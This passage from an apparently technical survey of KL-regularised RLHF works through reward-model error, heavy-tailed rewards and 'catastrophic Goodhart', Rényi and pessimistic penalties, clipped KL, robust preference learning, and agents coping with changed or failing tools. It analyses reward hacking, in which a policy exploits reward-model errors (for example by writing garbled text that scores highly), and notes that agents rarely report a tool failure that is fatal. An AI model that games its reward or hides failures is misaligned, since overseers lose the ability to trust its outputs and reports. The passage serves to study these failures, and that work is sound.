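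$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \text{learned gain}-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\Bigl[\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\Delta/\tau}-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\Delta\Bigr].$$

The bracket measures how much the errors vary across the reference model's responses, and it is zero if every response has the same error.

Suppose that quality and error are independent and normally distributed over these responses, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the temperature is 1. Training then raises the learned reward by 2, at a KL divergence of 1. True quality rises by 1, and the formula guarantees a rise of at least 0.5.

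Now suppose the error has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.75 with quality, so that the reward model tends to overrate bad responses. Training again raises the learned reward by 2 at a KL divergence of 1, but true quality falls by 0.5. The formula guarantees only that quality falls by no more than 1. A developer who monitors only the learned reward and the KL divergence cannot tell the two cases apart.

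A single rare response can do more damage. Suppose the reference model writes a certain garbled response once in a million times. The garbled response has a true reward of 0, and every other response has a true reward of 1, which the reward model predicts correctly. The table shows what happens at temperature 1 as the learned reward of the garbled response rises.

| Learned reward of the garbled response | Its probability after training | KL-regularised value | Guarantee corrected for the error | True expected reward |
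|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00005 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 15 | 0.55 | 1.79 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.994 | 6.19 | 0.004 | 0.006 |

The sum must not exceed 1, but in the last row it is 486. The KL-regularised value looks excellent, but the model writes garbled text almost every time.

As a rough rule, the penalty keeps a response of probability $p$ rare until the error in its learned reward reaches $\tau\log(1/p)$, which is 13.8 here. Doubling the temperature doubles this limit. At temperature 2, the model would write the garbled response, which has a learned reward of 20, only 1.3 per cent of the time.

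### Heavy-tailed errors

The formula gives no guarantee if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-ct}$ for every positive $c$. The average of $e^{\Delta/\tau}$ is then infinite at every temperature.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in 2024 that the KL divergence itself is the problem. If rewards are heavy-tailed under the reference model, some other model has an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to zero. They construct such a model by moving a little probability onto extreme rewards.

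For example, suppose the reference model's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. Raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 to 1 per cent increases the average reward by more than 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the probability of a reward above a million to 0.001 per cent also increases the average by more than 10, but with a divergence of only 0.0003. If the reference model's reward exceeded $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$ instead, either change would need a divergence of about 10.

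When the extreme rewards are errors and true quality is light-tailed, such a model is no better than the reference model in the limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They show that such models exist, but training may not produce them, and a bounded reward rules them out.

They also prove a positive result. If error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, true quality grows without limit as the penalty weight falls to zero. Independence matters here. In one of their examples, quality has a standard normal distribution, and the error is normal with variance 4 when quality lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Yet if one selects responses with ever higher learned rewards, nearly all of them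 come from the noisy range, and their average quality tends to 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but within the noisy range better responses are still more likely to pass a high threshold.)

The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, gave mostly light-tailed rewards. They searched for high-scoring text and found nothing that a model could exploit with only a small KL divergence. If a model wrote the best text from this search 1 per cent of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Gao and colleagues had nevertheless found in earlier experiments that true performance eventually falls as the divergence grows. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors depend on quality, as in the example with a correlation of −0.75.

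### Stronger penalties on rare responses

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in a response's probability more heavily. The order-2 version is $\log(1+\chi^2)$, where $1+\chi^2$ is the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^2$ over the reference model's responses. The paper proves that for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed Rényi divergence limits how far the learned reward can rise.

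That is an upper limit on the learned reward, whereas a robustness guarantee needs a lower limit on the true one. A simple version follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Delta\ \le\ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\Delta^2}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2}.$$

Suppose the reward model overrates one response by 10,000, and the reference model writes that response once in $10^{12}$ responses. A model that writes it 1 per cent of the time has an average error of 100. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.22, but its $1+\chi^2$ is about $10^8$. Keeping $1+\chi^2$ below 100 would limit the average error to 0.1. But the developer has to know the typical size of the error under the reference model to calculate that limit, and no practical sample would contain a response this rare.

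Best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, has a similar safeguard. It can make a response at most $n$ times as likely as it is under the reference model. With $n=16$, the garbled response in the table would appear at most 0.0016 per cent of the time, whatever its learned reward.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on rewards raised to powers of up to 10, which made the rewards heavy-tailed. They used scores from a stronger reward model as a proxy for true quality. With a KL penalty, these scores rose and then collapsed as the trained model moved away from the reference model. With Rényi penalties, they usually rose and then levelled off. The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained a model to find token sequences that exploit weaknesses in a reward model. No humans judged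 the results in either experiment, and the comparison somewhat favours the Rényi penalties, because they all had the same weight as the KL penalty and the Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises.

Another option is to make the reward model pessimistic. If it never overrates a response, $\Delta$ is never positive, and the learned reward is a valid lower bound for any model, with or without a KL penalty. Consistent with this, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that the KL penalty helped greatly with an ordinary reward model but was unnecessary with a pessimistic one. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a penalty on the training gradient worked better than the KL penalty, particularly when the reward model was weak.

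### Reward shift and clipped KL

Developers train a reward model on responses from earlier models, then use it to score a model whose responses keep changing. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the resulting error. The analysis also accounts for the common practice of clipping the log ratio $\ell=\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ to between $-c$ and $c$, which keeps a few extreme responses from destabilising training.

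Their bound applies to rewards between 0 and 1. The developer estimates the regularised objective from $n$ prompts with $K$ responses each, using the learned reward and the clipped log ratio. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this estimate differs from the objective with the true reward and the exact KL penalty by at most

$$(1+2\tau c)\Bigl(\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nK}}\Bigr)+C\sqrt{L}+\tau\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(|\ell|-c,0)\bigr].$$

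The first term is sampling error. It is about 0.07 with 10,000 prompts, four responses per prompt, $\tau=0.1$, $c=10$ and 95 per cent confidence.

In the second term, $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on its own training distribution, and $C$ is $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ between the distribution of prompts and responses in use and that training distribution. The bound therefore covers every true reward function within a given root-mean-square distance of the learned one, including functions for which the errors are linked across prompts. But $C$ can grow very quickly with the length of a response. If the squared probability ratio averages 1.05 per token, independently across tokens, $C$ is about 11.5 for a 100-token response. A root-mean-square reward error of 0.1 then makes the term 1.15, which exceeds the whole range of the reward. Tang and colleagues add that developers usually cannot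 observe $L$, because the true reward cannot be read from preference labels.

The third term is the error introduced by clipping, and more data does not reduce it. Clipping weakens the penalty on the responses where it is most needed. In the last row of the earlier table, the log ratio of the garbled response is 13.8. Clipping it at 10 would raise the calculated objective from 6.19 to 9.98, although the model's true reward is still 0.006. Tang and colleagues recommend choosing $c$ to balance this error against sampling error. With the numbers above, that means clipping about 4 per cent of responses.

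The theorem applies to a model chosen before the evaluation. A second theorem, which has a larger sampling term, covers models chosen using the evaluation data. Both theorems bound an average over prompts from one distribution, so the model may still do very badly on particular prompts.

### Changes in people's preferences

Distributionally robust alignment instead addresses the problem that future users' preferences may differ from those of the people who supplied the training data. Training minimises the worst average loss over an uncertainty set, which contains all distributions of preference data within some distance of the training distribution.

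Suppose 90 per cent of the comparisons come from people who like short answers and 10 per cent from people who like long ones. A model that predicts the first group's choices perfectly and always gets the second group's wrong has an average loss of 0.1. A set with a KL radius of 0.154 includes a 70/30 split, under which the loss is 0.3. Training for the worst case therefore gives the smaller group more weight. Unlike a KL set, a Wasserstein set can include a group that is missing from the data, because it measures how far the records would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

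Sahu and Wells describe two approaches from 2025. One uses KL and Wasserstein sets with direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The other uses total variation and Wasserstein sets, both with and without a reward model. Sahu and Wells themselves combine KL, Wasserstein and $\chi^2$ sets with REBEL, a simpler method that fits differences in reward between two responses.

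They prove that the squared error between the trained parameters and their target shrinks like $d/n$ for $n$ comparisons and $d$ parameters, compared with $\sqrt{d/n}$ in the 2025 analyses. With 1,000 parameters and 100,000 comparisons, that is 0.01 instead of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in known features, that the policy has a matching log-linear form, and that the data cover all the relevant directions. A neural language model does not meet the first two assumptions when training changes its internal features. The theorem also bounds only the parameter error, and an accurate solution to the robust problem may still have a low worst-case reward.

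The new method outperformed earlier robust and ordinary methods when the mix of preferences changed, in experiments on emotional tone, a benchmark with several objectives, and helpfulness and harmlessness. The experiments covered only selected mixes, not every distribution in the set.

### Agents whose tools change

Once a model can call tools, the transition kernel is no longer known. A search service may time out, or a supplier may rename a parameter. Either change affects every state in which the agent uses that tool, so the uncertainty is coupled across states.

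The KL penalty does not guarantee worst-case performance when a tool stops working, just as it does not for other changes in transitions. Suppose the reference model completes 90 per cent of its tasks with the help of one tool. If that tool stops working, the model's success rate can fall to zero, and a penalty for departing from this model does not favour a policy that could work without the tool.

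*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such changes on 21 models by applying 22 types of change to 199 tasks. Typing errors and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Misleading names and descriptions, such as a more expensive tool with "Budget" in its name, lowered it by about 40 points. Errors returned by the first tool call lowered it by about 30 points, even though the agent could try again. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

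They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on altered tasks, which included changed wording, extra tools and misleading descriptions, but no tool errors. The table compares it with other versions of the same model.

| Training | Accuracy with no change | With misleading tool information | With tool errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool training | 60.8% | 16.2% | 37.1% |
| Supervised, unaltered tasks | 59.8% | 15.5% | 2.1% |
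| Reinforcement learning, unaltered tasks | 63.8% | 18.8% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, altered tasks | 64.3% | 31.2% | 41.2% |

The two reinforcement-learning runs used the same KL coefficient, so the improvement between them came from the change in tasks. Reinforcement learning on unaltered tasks may have made the model slightly worse at handling tool errors than it was before tool training, although the difference is small compared with the uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain in the last row to the model giving up less often after an error.

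Persistence helps only if the fault is temporary. When a tool has failed for good, the agent should stop and report the problem. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) found that agents rarely did so after a fatal error, whether they were trained on examples or by reinforcement learning. Both kinds also did worse when a tool returned an empty result. The same patterns appeared with a real driving-distance service, so they were not just a product of simulated tools.

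Adding failures to training can also hinder learning. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter agent learned about equally well when up to 5 per cent of its tool calls failed at random, but learning became slower and less stable at 10 per cent. The final tests had no failures, so they don't measure how well the agent copes with broken tools.

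### Penalising differences between interfaces

A KL term that compares the agent with itself can help when a software change renames the agent's tools. An agent may learn to recognise a tool by its name without reading the description. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) tests for this by renaming the tools and translating the agent's calls back, so the task stays the same.

Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, present each training task to the agent through two interfaces. Both replace the tool names with neutral labels. The second also shuffles the tools and adds an inferior copy of each. The penalty is the KL divergence between the agent's choices of tool in the two versions, after matching equivalent tools. On function-calling tasks, new kinds of interface change lowered a trained agent's accuracy by nearly 25 per cent, and the method recovered 10.5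 per cent without lowering accuracy on the original interface.

This penalty could lead to a bound on how much the agent's chance of success falls. By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL divergence between two distributions is $k$, the probability of any event differs between them by at most $\sqrt{k/2}$. Suppose the divergence is 0.02 at each decision and the interface change leaves the underlying task the same. The agent's chance of success can then fall by at most 10 percentage points on a task with one decision, and by at most 45 points on a task with 20. But the divergence would have to include the arguments of each call, which Tajdini and colleagues leave out. Someone would also have to prove the limit of 0.02 for every interface in the set, whereas training only lowers an average over sampled ones.

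An update can change what a tool does as well as what the agent sees, such as the tool's name. If the tool's behaviour changes, the agent may have to learn the new behaviour during the task. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes ToolEVO, a 2025 method that uses tree search to detect and adapt to changes in a tool's name, inputs or behaviour. As with other coupled changes, a policy that remembers earlier results can do better than one that does not.

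None of these agent studies proves a worst-case bound, and the developer of a deployed agent cannot derive one from the KL penalty. Testing the agent on every change in a short list could give a statistical bound, as with the walls in the grid example. For the 22 types of change in *AgentRobustBench*, a bound 0.05 below the observed accuracy would require about 1,220 runs per type at 95 per cent overall confidence. If the changes can also occur together, there are more than 4 million combinations to test.
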